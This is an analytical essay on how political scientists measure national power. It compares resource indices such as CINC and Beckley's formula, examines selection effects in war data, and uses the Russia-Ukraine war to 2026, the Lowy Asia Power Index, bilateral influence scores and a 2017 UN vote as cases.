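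If 100 disputes produce 80 stalemates, 14 wins for the stronger side and 6 wins for the weaker side, the stronger side wins 70 percent of the decided disputes. But a forecaster who ignores power can be right in 80 of the 100 disputes by always guessing stalemate. Knowing which side is stronger would not make the guesses more accurate, because stalemate is still the best guess in every dispute.

Researchers usually compare such models by scoring their probabilities, which is fairer than scoring single guesses. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

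| Forecaster | Chance of stalemate | Chance stronger side wins | Chance weaker side wins | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know who is stronger | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.639 |
| Knows who is stronger | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.623 |

Knowing who is stronger reduces the penalty by less than 3 percent. From the same invented data, Beckley could therefore correctly report a 70 percent success rate, while Carroll and Kenkel could correctly report that the ratio predicts barely better than guessing.

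The samples also differ. Beckley's 54 wars leave out the world wars and other wars between coalitions, and his 276 disputes are a small share of the more than 2,000 recorded since 1816. Comparing two states' resources is easier when no other state is fighting, so his figures may overstate how well power indices would predict the outcome of a war with several states on each side.

Beckley's figures are more useful to someone who is certain that a fight will produce a winner, and Carroll and Kenkel's to a government that wants to know whether a threat will work, because the threat will most likely achieve nothing. However, a stalemate can be a success for a state that wants no change, such as one defending its border against another state's demand for territory. Neither test records this, because neither is based on who was trying to get whom to do what.

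### Fights that weak states avoid

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and bases and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states gave in. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded it in November. A list of wars includes only Finland, where Soviet resources brought results slowly and with heavy losses, and omits the three countries where they brought results immediately.

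Statisticians call this a *selection effect*, meaning that the cases in the data differ systematically from the missing cases. Suppose 100 pairs of states have a quarrel. In 60 of them, one side is far stronger and would win a war 90 percent of the time. In the other 40, the sides are nearly equal and the slightly stronger one would win 55 percent of the time. If all of them fought, the stronger side would win 54 + 22 = 76 wars. Now suppose that in 50 of the 60 unequal pairs the weaker side gives way. That leaves 50 wars, of which the stronger side wins 9 + 22 = 31, or 62 percent. Counting the quarrels where the weaker side gave way, the stronger side gets what it wants in 50 + 31 = 81 of the 100. The real distortion is probably larger, because weak states that choose to fight are more likely than those that give way to have good terrain, a powerful friend or unusual resolve.

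Beckley himself had used this argument in 2010 against the coin-flip claim. He wrote that states that go to war tend to be closely matched in some combination of capability and resolve, so it is unsurprising if resources alone predict the winner badly. He concluded that war outcomes could not be used to assess military power, but in 2018 he used them to test net resources. The later test still has some value because both indices are tested on the same wars, but selection may not affect them equally. If governments consider population and army size when deciding whether to fight, the wars that happen will be those in which these numbers are least informative. Net resources could then predict winners better partly because governments had overlooked them.

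Selection doesn't explain all of Beckley's results. When weaker states give way, this should remove more one-sided cases from a list of wars than from a list of disputes, which also includes threats. Resources should therefore predict the outcomes of disputes better, but all three of his measures did worse on disputes than on wars. One likely reason is that many disputes concern small matters, for which the stronger state won't use many of its resources.

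The theory also assumes that governments judge their chances fairly well. Lindley and Schildkraut tested this by counting how often the state that started a war went on to win it. Before 1900 it won more than 70 percent of the time, as one would expect if states chose their wars carefully. Since 1945 it has won only about a third of the time. Lindley and Schildkraut blame miscalculation and misperception. Some of these governments may have known the odds were bad but thought waiting would be worse, and a state that fails to win does not always lose. Even so, a drop this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers in recent wars had good reason to expect to win.

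Evidence about which pairs of states fight is less clear than the theory suggests. *The Balance of Power and War* tests which states started armed confrontations between 1816 and 2014. Doubling one state's CINC score relative to the other's raises the odds that it will start one by about 6 percent, while sharing a border multiplies them by 23. When the same data are used to test only whether a pair fights, not who starts it, more unequal pairs fight less often. The two results are compatible if weak states usually give way to strong ones and the stronger state is more likely to start the fights that do occur between unequal states, although the chapter treats them as contradictory. In both tests, relative power makes almost no practical difference to the chance of conflict in any given year.

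Selection also causes a problem for the machine-learning measures, because researchers use them for pairs of states that have never fought. *Predicting the costs of war* describes a similar score for expected casualties. Its models were trained on battle deaths in wars and fatal disputes from 1816 to 2007, and the best one was used to estimate the cost of a war between every pair of states in that period. This model predicted deaths in cases outside its training data 25 percent better than a model with no information about the states, and 9 percent better than a simple linear model with the same information. This is progress on a question that nearly every forecaster got wrong in 1991, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The estimates for peaceful pairs are also less certain than the rest, because they are based on data from states that chose to fight.

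### Income per head as a measure of skill

Beckley's formula may work because armies from richer countries fight better, which is not the reason he gave in 2018. In 2010 he compared armies in hundreds of battles fought from 1898 to 1987 and reported that, soldier for soldier, those of richer, more developed countries regularly fought better than those of poorer ones. He argued that richer countries have better, more reliable equipment and more skilled soldiers. Other scholars had credited democracy, education or Western culture. Once Beckley took economic development into account, education and culture no longer made a significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies fight slightly worse.

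If that explanation is right, multiplying GDP by GDP per head allows for the cost of feeding and policing a population, but also brings in a rough estimate of how well the army fights, which most writers would count as conversion. The index could then predict outcomes better than CINC even if the three costs hardly mattered. This may help a forecaster, but it complicates the argument over resources and conversion, because a rich country's victory would count as evidence for both sides.

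Oil states help to separate the explanations. Many have high incomes per head and few people to support, so they should have large net resources, but they earn their money by pumping oil rather than by employing skilled factory workers. Plithides (2025), in *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars*, studied more than 200 battles fought between 1970 and 2020, 48 percent of which involved at least one state that depended on oil or gas income. These states consistently suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they were richer and spent more per soldier on equipment and training.

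Plithides attributes at least 70 percent of this relationship to the decline of manufacturing. Oil income pushes up wages and the currency, so local factories can't compete, and the country has fewer of the mechanics, engineers and suppliers that a modern army needs. Saudi Arabia bought 315 Abrams tanks in the 1990s but stored 200 of them because it had no trained crews for them. In its 1977 war with Egypt, Libya had 1,200 modern tanks but only 600 men trained to operate them. Western countries have lost factories too, but Plithides argues that their software, logistics and engineering firms still provide skilled people.

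These results suggest that income per head predicts how well an army fights largely because richer countries usually have more technical skill, and that it is misleading when the income comes from extracting natural resources. However, the results concern casualties, so they are open to Beckley's objection that an army can lose more men and still win. Rulers who depend on oil revenue may also fear coups more than other rulers do and weaken their own armies for that reason, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of losing factories. Plithides advises defence planners to look at manufacturing capacity and workforce skills instead of national wealth, though these are also resources that an analyst can measure before a war.

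## Russia and Ukraine since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it led Ukraine in nearly every resource that power indices count, and many Western officials and experts expected it to win within weeks. In December 2026 the two armies are still fighting, the front has barely moved for months, and President Volodymyr Zelensky still governs from Kyiv. Russia's attempt at a quick victory became a long war of attrition, so the same two countries provide evidence about how much resources matter in each kind of war.

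### The balance before the invasion

Russia spent $65.9 billion on its armed forces in 2021, or 4.1% of its GDP, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's fact sheet *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2021* (Lopes da Silva, Tian and colleagues, 2022). Ukraine spent $5.9 billion, or 3.2% of its GDP, according to the institute's figures in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *World military expenditures pass 2 trillion for first time*. These figures imply a GDP of about $1.6 trillion for Russia and $184 billion for Ukraine.

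| Measure, 2021 | Russia | Ukraine | Russia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $1,607 billion | $184 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Military spending | $65.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 11 to 1 |
| Active troops | about 900,000 | about 200,000 | 4.5 to 1 |
| CINC | about 0.034 | about 0.007 | 5 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per head (Ukraine = 1) | 22 | 1 | 22 to 1 |

The CINC scores are rough estimates from published figures for 2021, and the last row assumes populations of 144 million and 42 million. Beckley's formula, which had matched more past winners than CINC, gave Russia a much larger lead than CINC did, because Russia's GDP per head was also about two and a half times Ukraine's.

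Some American intelligence officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end a few weeks later. They knew a great deal about Russia, and American and British agencies had correctly predicted the invasion. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien 2024), a study of the failed forecasts, faults experts for examining Russia's new weapons and military reforms closely while paying much less attention to Ukraine. Baldwin had warned against this in the 1970s, insisting that an estimate of power has to include the target from the start.

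### What Russia wanted and what it got

Russia sent nearly 200,000 troops to seize Ukraine, destabilize or overthrow its government and neutralize its army, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Russia* (2024). In December 2021 Moscow had demanded a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO, and on the morning of the invasion President Vladimir Putin warned other countries not to interfere. These aims had different targets, so a relational measure of power needs to score each one separately.

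| Aim | Main target | Position in December 2026 | Russia's achieved control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the government | Ukraine's leaders and public | Zelensky is still president | None |
| Seize territory | Ukraine's army | Russia holds about a fifth of the country | Large, but well short of the aim |
| Keep Ukraine out of NATO | NATO governments | Ukraine is not a member | Uncertain, perhaps small |
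| Deter direct intervention | NATO governments | No member has openly sent troops to fight | Probably large |

The territory Russia controls includes Crimea and the parts of the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, that Russia or its allies held before 2022. Russia still does not control all of Donetsk region, its main target.

Ukraine's absence from NATO is a smaller success for Russia by Dahl's formula than it appears. NATO promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, but it set no date, and several members were in no hurry to admit it. If Ukraine had a 5% chance of joining by 2026 without an invasion, the invasion lowered that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so Russia's power over the outcome was at most 0.05. The invasion also led Finland to join NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, which Russia did not want. Ukraine has since become a candidate for European Union membership and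 is negotiating over Western security guarantees.

Russia was much more successful at deterring the United States and its allies from sending troops to fight in Ukraine. The United States had ruled this out before the war started, so some of the restraint would have occurred without any Russian threat on the day of the invasion. But American officials gave the risk of a war between nuclear powers as their reason, and in 1991 a coalition had gone to war for Kuwait against Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear arsenal is therefore the most likely explanation for its clearest success, and CINC doesn't count nuclear weapons. The arsenal did not stop NATO countries from arming Ukraine, though it probably made them slower to send tanks and long-range missiles.

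### The failure near Kyiv and the reversals of 2022

Russia had about 900,000 active troops but could use only a fraction of them in the invasion. About a third of its forces were conscripts, whom it could not legally send abroad because Putin had called the invasion a "special military operation" and not declared war. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the ground forces, airborne troops and naval infantry were available. Russia sent them in as perhaps 130 battalion tactical groups, which are small mixed units of infantry, armour and artillery. Official statements had suggested that each group had about 800 soldiers, but most had 400 to 600, which gives a total of between 52,000 and 78,000. The rest of the invasion force was made up of support units, headquarters, national guardsmen and militias from the occupied east.

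These groups had plenty of vehicles but too few infantry. Russian planners had expected a future war to be fast and dispersed, with missiles and artillery doing most of the killing. They had cut infantry battalions from about 500 soldiers to 345, and many had fewer than 280. Such an army could fight a short local war but could not besiege cities or hold a large country. Kofman thinks the political assumptions behind the invasion made matters worse by producing an unworkable plan.

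Russian forces advanced quickly at first because Ukraine had too few troops in the north and shallow, unprepared defences in the south. Russia took more than 110,000 square kilometres in less than a month, according to *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle 2022). But its columns kept to the roads, outran their supplies and lost heavily to ambushes and artillery. In March and early April Ukraine recovered over 50,000 square kilometres around Kyiv and in the north.

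Ukraine then mobilized, and by the middle of 2022 it had around 700,000 people in its armed forces. Although it had less than a quarter of the troops in the table, it now had far more soldiers in the war than Russia. CINC excludes reservists, so its count left out most of the army that Russia would face. In September Ukraine broke through in the Kharkiv region and retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in under two weeks. An offensive around Kherson, in the south, made little progress for over a month, until Russia's supply problems west of the Dnipro river helped Ukraine advance. Ukraine recovered the city in November.

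### Skill, attrition and scale

Biddle attributes this pattern to force employment. Both armies had drones and precision missiles all year, and tanks took part in both the breakthroughs and the stalemates, so he doubts that new technology explains why one offensive took days and another months. The defences varied much more. Where troops had prepared several lines, kept reserves and could get supplies, attackers gained ground slowly and with heavy losses. Thin lines with nothing behind them broke quickly, especially if the defenders were poorly motivated. Armies that used the modern system therefore got the same results it had produced since 1917.

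Kofman puts more weight on attrition. Russia lost many of its best soldiers in the first weeks and kept attacking through the summer, which left its army "effectively broken" by autumn. Some of its units near Kharkiv had only 25 to 40 percent of their troops, and national guardsmen and Luhansk militia held the forward positions. In his account, Ukraine could manoeuvre in September because months of fighting had worn the Russians down.

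The two explanations partly overlap. A thin line reflects poor force employment if the commander has troops to spare, and a shortage of resources if he doesn't. Biddle himself writes that Russia's force was too small to avoid taking a risk somewhere, and that its commanders put their better units in Kherson and accepted the risk in Kharkiv. Attrition made a break in the line likely, and the commanders' choice meant that it happened in Kharkiv.

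Kofman adds to Biddle's theory the difficulty of using good methods with a large force. During 2023 small Russian units became better at combining infantry, artillery, drones and electronic jamming, but larger formations still couldn't manoeuvre. A company can attack with a few competent officers, but a division needs experienced staff to get dozens of companies, engineers and artillery to act in the right order. Russia had lost many of these people. It also trains most recruits inside their units instead of at central schools, so sending the officers to the front left few people to teach the 300,000 men Putin called up in September 2022. These men could hold trenches long before they could attack. If skill is a resource, as Baldwin thought, a long war uses it up much faster than an army can replace it.

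Ukraine faced the same problem in June 2023, when it attacked in the south with new brigades that NATO countries had equipped, and trained for a few months. The Russians had laid deep minefields, dug several lines of trenches and filled them with mobilized troops. Over four months, Ukraine inflicted significant losses but advanced less than 20 kilometres and did not get near the coast it hoped to reach. Biddle would emphasize the depth of the defence, and Kofman the difficulty of coordinating inexperienced brigades against an army that was no longer short of men, but we can't separate these causes using one battle.

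A later case slightly favours Biddle. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly defended stretch of border into Russia's Kursk region and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres in about two weeks, while Russia had the advantage almost everywhere else. Russia's army as a whole was not exhausted, but its shallow defence in Kursk still failed. Russia brought in reserves and North Korean soldiers, and had recovered nearly all the ground by the following spring.

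### Whether a long war favours the side with more

Mearsheimer expects material resources to matter most in long wars of attrition. Russia's recovery after 2022 supports this view. It called up men, devoted much of its economy to the military and replaced huge losses that would have defeated a smaller country. Because it could afford large bonuses for volunteers, it recruited without another mobilization. By late 2023 it had more soldiers, equipment and ammunition than Ukraine. However, Kofman found that these advantages brought only small gains, with heavy losses and no significant breakthrough. This was still true two and a half years after he finished his research.

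Artillery shells show why GDP is a poor guide even to a war that depends on industrial output. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making around three million shells a year, about two and a half times as many as Europe and America could make for Ukraine, even though the United States, the European Union and Britain had a combined GDP more than 25 times Russia's. Ukrainian gunners were rationing shells. Western governments had let their shell factories shrink after the Cold War, and even a rich country needs years to build new ones. In Mearsheimer's terms, the West had not yet turned its latent power into military power.

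Drones have partly made up for this. A poorer country can afford to build them in very large numbers, and Ukraine, which had only a small drone industry before the war, now uses them to stop infantry and vehicles many kilometres behind the front. In the last week of November 2026, Ukrainian drones hit oil facilities more than 1,100 kilometres inside Russia, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), from a newsletter that measures the front every week. Putin acknowledged the rising economic cost of such attacks. Russia launched 917 long-range attack drones that week, its lowest total in 14 weeks.

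Russia's larger population gives it an advantage only if people go to the front. The economist Janis Kluge estimates that about 263,000 people signed Russian military contracts in the first nine months of 2026, or 29,000 a month, nearly 10 percent fewer than a year earlier (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties in November at 68,104. That figure comes from Russia's enemy, and some of the wounded will return, but if it is even half right, volunteers barely cover the losses. Russia has millions of other men of military age, but Putin has avoided calling them up since 2022, and in October 57 percent of Russians polled said they feared a general mobilization.

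This reluctance fits Mack's theory, because Ukraine cannot conquer Russia and the war is therefore a limited one for Russians. The heavy losses Russia has already accepted are harder to explain by the stakes alone. Bonuses, repression and recruitment from prisons and poorer regions have kept the political damage from each death low.

### Whose resources to count

The table of resources for 2021 compares Russia with Ukraine alone, which leaves Ukraine's survival unexplained. If the whole economies of the countries supporting Ukraine are added, Russia faces an opponent more than 25 times as rich, and it becomes hard to explain how Russia survived. Neither comparison matches the forces that fought in the war.

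Comparing military spending works better for 2023. By the Stockholm institute's figures, Russia spent about $109 billion that year and Ukraine about $65 billion, and other countries gave Ukraine at least $35 billion in military aid. With aid included, Russia's lead had shrunk from 11 to 1 to 1.1 to 1, and neither side's offensives moved the front very far that year. A simple comparison of money therefore fits the stalemate of 2023 quite well, and this is the best evidence the war offers for measuring power by resources.

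But nobody could have made this count in February 2022, because foreign governments had not yet decided how much aid to send. They made many of those decisions after Ukraine held Kyiv. If Kyiv had fallen in the first week, most of the $35 billion would never have arrived, and an analyst looking back would have seen a weak state without serious allies. Organski and Kugler's estimates for South Vietnam had the same problem.

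The sensible rule is to count aid once it has arrived and the recipient can use it, and to weight promised aid by the probability that it will arrive. Ukraine's 2027 budget, for example, depends on a European loan that the EU had still not approved at the end of November, so an analyst estimating Ukraine's strength next summer should discount that money instead of leaving it out or counting it in full. The same rule applies to the shells and soldiers Russia gets from North Korea. It also helps prevent double counting, because a foreign grant that pays for a Ukrainian drone factory appears in Ukraine's own budget.

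Measures of power need another adjustment when aid comes with conditions. Until November 2024, the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia, even though Ukraine already had them. Donors can also stop giving aid, as the United States did in 2025 when it stopped donating most new weapons and European governments began buying them for Ukraine. An analyst who simply adds the donors' resources to Ukraine's will miss that the donors have influence over Ukraine as well as Russia, and that their aims sometimes differ from Kyiv's.

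### The front and the losses in December 2026

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the fighting, found that Russia lost more ground than it took in October 2026, for the second month running. It concluded that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). The institute assessed that Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres in November. If Ukraine's casualty figures are right, at least 3,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded for each square kilometre of that gain.

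Other observers disagree even about whether Russia gained or lost territory. Black Bird Group, which also tracks the war, calculated that Russian-held territory shrank by 88 square kilometres in November and by 257 over three months (Kostenko, 2026, *Ukraine's armed forces won back 88 km² in November*). Analysts draw the line differently where small groups of soldiers have slipped past each other's positions. Resource measures are supposed to predict achieved control, yet even when control means territory on a map, careful analysts disagree about whether it grew or shrank. The changes are tiny by either estimate, since 257 square kilometres is about 0.04 percent of Ukraine.

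Russia's losses are better documented than those of most armies still at war. In November hackers gave journalists a database from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, with nearly all death registrations since 2021. Reporters checked it against their own list of named soldiers, inheritance records and court rulings, and found at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September (Mediazona, *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). Because registration can take years when a soldier goes missing, they also estimated the deaths not yet registered, using methods that insurers apply to late claims. This brought the total to more than 700,000 (Meduza, *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine*, 2026). The 490,000 figure is much more certain, because the higher one depends on how many of the missing are dead.

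Ukraine's official count of Russian casualties, including both dead and wounded, was 1,660,339 on 2 December, according to The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* (2026). Armies usually exaggerate the enemy's losses, but this total would look low if 700,000 Russian soldiers had died, since an army normally has more than two wounded for each soldier killed. Ukraine publishes much less about its own dead, so there is no reliable loss-exchange ratio for the war.

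### Which forecasts have held

The prediction of a quick Russian victory failed within six weeks. After Kharkiv, many hoped that Ukraine would keep advancing, and Biddle wrote in November 2022 that further gains looked likely, but the 2023 offensive failed. His more general prediction, that both sides would continue to take ground quickly from shallow defences and slowly from deep ones, has been more accurate, as Kursk and the long battles in Donetsk show. The Heritage Foundation's 2024 judgement that Russia had no prospect of complete victory still stands.

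The newest military forecast, from the newsletter Jomini of the West, cannot be scored yet. It gives an 80 to 95 percent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. The newsletter had listed in advance four developments that would lower this estimate, and none had occurred by 30 November. But Russia gained ground on its main axes that week at more than twice its recent rate, while Ukraine gained none.

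Forecasts of peace have been inaccurate. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, said afterwards that the talks could succeed before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Russia and Ukraine had agreed on a large exchange of prisoners but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees. Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) reported that American, European and Ukrainian officials met on 4 December to prepare a common position, and that Britain and France accused Russia of stalling. Three days later the Kremlin denied that the process had stalled but said it had no plans for another three-way round in 2026, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine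 talks by year-end* (2026). Ukraine has been unable to make Russia stop fighting after nearly five years of war, and it has not given in to Russia's demand for the rest of Donetsk.

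## Indices that score influence separately from resources

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published the Asia Power Index since 2018. Unlike CINC, the index has separate scores for resources and influence. It covers 27 countries and territories, including outside powers such as the United States. The institute's *What is Power?* defines power as a state's capacity "to direct or influence the behaviour of other states", as well as other actors and events. This is close to Dahl's definition, but the index mostly counts things that might give a state this capacity.

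### How the Asia Power Index works

A country's overall score, out of 100, is a weighted average of eight measures built from 131 indicators. The four resource measures have 55% of the weight and the four influence measures have 45%.

| Measure | Type | Weight | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | Resources | 17.5% | GDP, official reserves, high-tech exports |
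| Military capability | Resources | 17.5% | Spending, troops, weapons, combat experience |
| Resilience | Resources | 10% | Energy supplies, internal stability, nuclear deterrence |
| Future resources | Resources | 10% | Forecasts of GDP, military spending and workforce |
| Economic relationships | Influence | 15% | Trade, investment, foreign aid |
| Defence networks | Influence | 10% | Alliances, joint exercises, arms sales |
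| Diplomatic influence | Influence | 10% | Embassies, UN votes, experts' opinions of leaders |
| Cultural influence | Influence | 10% | Foreign students, tourism, online searches for news media |

Lowy scores each indicator by where a country falls between the worst and best performers:

Score = 100 × (country − worst) / (best − worst)

As with CINC, a state's score can change because of what other states do. If the leading country had 270 diplomatic posts and the last had 20, a second country with 145 would score 50. If the leader then opened 50 more posts, the second country's score would fall to about 42, even if it had closed none.

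Lowy's experts chose the weights, and its website lets readers change the main ones. Lowy found that the data affect the rankings more than the weights do. The index includes Beckley's measure, GDP × GDP per head, using forecasts for 2035. According to the Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), this indicator has 0.83% of the total weight, so it changes a country's overall score by less than one point.

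In the 2026 edition of the Lowy Asia Power Index, the United States scored 78.9, China 73.6, India 40.5, Japan 38.6 and Russia 32.2 (Makhana Mornings, *Lowy Asia Power Index 2026*, 2026). Lowy calls any country with at least 40 points a major power (Singh, *India Rises in Asia Power List*, 2026), so India qualifies but Japan, 1.9 points behind, doesn't.

### The power gap

The Lowy Institute also compares each country's influence with what its resources would predict. As described in *The Power Gap*, it plots influence scores against resource scores and fits a straight line by linear regression. A country's *power gap* is its distance above or below the line. If the line predicts an influence score of 30 for a country that scores 38, its gap is +8.

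Japan had the largest positive gap in 2025, at 11.3, while Russia's was −6.8. Influence has 45% of the weight, so if the gap is in points of influence, Japan's extra influence raised its overall score by about 5.1 points and Russia's shortfall lowered its score by about 3.1. The table applies these amounts to the 2026 scores, assuming the gaps have stayed the same.

| | Power gap, 2025 | Effect on overall score | Overall score, 2026 | Score with only the predicted influence |
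|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | +11.3 | +5.1 | 38.6 | 33.5 |
| Russia | −6.8 | −3.1 | 32.2 | 35.3 |

With only the influence their resources predict, Russia would rank above Japan.

Japan ranked second for diplomatic influence in 2025 but tenth for resilience, according to the Lowy Institute's *Japan* (2025). Its power gap grew by 0.3 even though its overall score fell by 0.1 and its diplomatic score fell sharply. The Lowy Institute's *Status quo Japan* points to Japan's appeal to Asian migrants and tourists, which held up while its resources weakened. Weaker resources also lower the influence that the line predicts, so a state can improve its power gap by becoming weaker, as long as its influence falls more slowly than the prediction. Australia similarly kept the second-largest gap, with steady influence and relatively declining resources, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia faces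 challenges*.

Lowy treats the gap as a measure of how well a country converts resources into influence in Asia. Russia's shortfall is weak evidence of poor conversion, because Lowy itself attributes it to Russia's position on the edge of the region. The resource and influence measures also have different domains, since most of the military indicators count Russian forces wherever they are, including those fighting in Ukraine, while the influence measures mostly concern Asia.

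North Korea's gap was −8.2, because it has nuclear weapons but few diplomatic or economic ties. The main purpose of those weapons is presumably to deter an attack, and no country has attacked North Korea since it acquired them. But Lowy counts nuclear deterrence as a resource, so successfully deterring an attack does not raise North Korea's influence score.

### Why ties are not the same as influence

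Most of Lowy's influence indicators measure the means of influence. An embassy in Jakarta makes it easier to ask Indonesia for something, but the number of embassies doesn't measure whether anyone asked or whether Indonesia agreed. The expert surveys come closer to measuring influence itself, since they concern how effectively leaders pursue their countries' interests. However, the experts know which countries are large and rich, and may assume that these countries get their way.

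Lowy includes how often a country votes with others at the United Nations, which is actual conduct. In the 2026 edition, the United States' score on this measure fell by 36.6 points. Marston and Sato (2026), in *United States stumbles*, link the fall to American unilateralism and a tendency to vote alone. They also report that American diplomatic influence fell by 6 points to 76.7, the largest drop since the index began, after a war with Iran, tariffs on trading partners and withdrawals from UN bodies. Diplomatic influence has a weight of 10%, so this drop lowered the overall American score by only 0.6 points.

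A measure of voting agreement gives the same score whether A persuaded B or B persuaded A. Dahl's chameleon, a senator who always joined the majority, would score very well without influencing anyone. A country that begins voting alone will score badly, even if every government it influenced before still does what it asks on trade or defence.

An overall influence score also doesn't show which countries a state can influence. Lowy's separate Southeast Asia Influence Index does, because it scores outside partners in each country. NZIIA's *Is the US really losing to China in Southeast Asia?* reports that the index uses 60 indicators and shows a consistent Chinese presence almost everywhere, while American influence is concentrated in the Philippines and Singapore. An American official who wants help from Cambodia would learn more from these country scores than from a regional average.

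### Adding embassies to CINC

*Reconsidering Power in International Relations* (Akgül and Renda, 2020) proposes adding a relational element to CINC, while keeping its objective data, to account for states that seem more powerful than their material capabilities suggest. One addition is the number of a state's diplomatic missions abroad. Akgül and Renda regard missions as a product of national power, because they cost money and need the host's consent, and as a source of it, because they help governments trade, bargain and avoid misunderstandings.

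The gain looks small in their own comparison. Four of the top five states by CINC were in the same order by number of missions, and the next 15 had roughly equal numbers. Missions would therefore add little information about the largest states and hardly distinguish the others. Adding them as a seventh, equally weighted component would probably also narrow the differences between states, since missions are spread more evenly than steel production. For example, a state with a CINC score of 0.20 and 3% of the world's missions would fall to (6 × 0.20 + 0.03) / 7, or about 0.18.

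Akgül and Renda's other addition is *war proneness*, a state's record of using force. They argue that past wars make a state look able and willing to use its resources. Such a reputation can frighten a neighbour into giving way. But they want to count military activity whether it ended well or badly, so the Vietnam War would add to American power. Frequent wars might even be a sign that a state's threats fail.

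### Scoring pairs of countries

The Pardee Institute, a forecasting centre at the University of Denver, scores influence separately for each pair of countries and in each direction. Jonathan Moyer and colleagues introduced its Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity index in 2018. The basic formula is

A's capacity to influence B = bandwidth between A and B × B's dependence on A

*Bandwidth* is the volume of ties between two states, A and B, including trade, diplomatic representation, shared memberships of international organizations, arms transfers and alliances. *Dependence* is how much B relies on A, for example for trade, aid or weapons. Bandwidth is the same in both directions, but dependence usually differs. The index multiplies the two, so A needs both to score highly for influence over B. Two large economies may trade a great deal without either relying much on the other, while a small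 state may depend on a partner but have so few ties with it that the partner has few ways of applying pressure.

Trade between China and Japan gives a simplified example. The full index also includes political and security ties and puts its indicators on a common scale. China accounted for 22.8% of Japan's trade in 2024, by Lowy's figures, and this trade was worth about 7.5% of Japan's GDP. Japan accounted for only about 5% of China's trade, worth around 1.6% of China's GDP. The table averages each country's two shares to get its dependence on the other, and uses an invented value of 0.5 for bandwidth.

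| | Bandwidth | Dependence of the target | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| China over Japan | 0.5 | (0.228 + 0.075) / 2 = 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Japan over China | 0.5 | (0.05 + 0.016) / 2 = 0.033 | 0.017 |

In this simplified version, China has about 4.6 times as much capacity to influence Japan as Japan has to influence China. The bandwidth value of 0.5 doesn't affect that ratio because it cancels out within a pair, but it matters when comparing across pairs, such as China's capacity to influence Japan with its capacity to influence Laos.

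In November 2025, China tried to use its economic ties to put pressure on Japan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japanese forces to act. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood, but she refused. She had already said before the travel warning that she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future, so the economic measures can't have caused that concession. China's much larger capacity gave it little visible control over Japan on this matter.

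This doesn't refute the index, since Moyer and colleagues claim to measure only a capacity. China might have done better with a demand that was less politically damaging to Takaichi at home. But the index would give the same score for both demands, because it specifies who can influence whom (the domain) but not on which issues (the scope). It also leaves out fear. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably kept NATO troops out of Ukraine, but it appears in neither bandwidth nor dependence. And a share of trade is only a rough proxy for dependence, which is the harm a state would suffer by going without what the other side supplies.

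### What direct observation requires

To observe A's influence on B directly, an analyst needs evidence of what B intended to do before A got involved, what A asked for, and how B responded. The analyst also needs a plausible account of what B would have done without A's pressure. This account is the hardest part, because nobody can observe the same government both with and without the pressure.

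A 2017 United Nations vote comes unusually close to meeting these requirements. On 30 November the General Assembly passed one of its regular resolutions on the status of Jerusalem. A week later the United States recognized the city as Israel's capital, and the Assembly prepared to vote on a resolution declaring such decisions void. President Donald Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted for it.

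| Vote on Jerusalem | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November, before the threat | 151 | 6 | 9 |
| 21 December, after the threat | 128 | 9 | 35 |

If support would otherwise have matched the first vote, American pressure reduced it by 23 votes, or about 15%. The resolution still passed easily, so the United States had some power over individual votes but none over the result. Many governments abstained, which was only part of what Washington wanted. Baldwin notes that an attempt at influence can also move its target in the wrong direction. Canada moved away from the American position, voting against the resolution in November but abstaining in December.

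However, the two texts differed. The December resolution was a response to an American decision, and some governments may have abstained to avoid a quarrel with an ally rather than to protect their aid. Those abstentions would still result from American influence, but not from the threat.

Researchers can reduce this problem by studying many votes. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) examined American aid and General Assembly votes for 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They found strong evidence that aid had bought agreement with the United States, mainly through grants and general budget support, which governments can spend fairly freely, but no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors. This is better evidence of influence than a count of aid or embassies because it links aid to changes in how governments voted. However, the United States may give more to governments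 that are already becoming friendlier, and aid figures don't include what American diplomats asked for.

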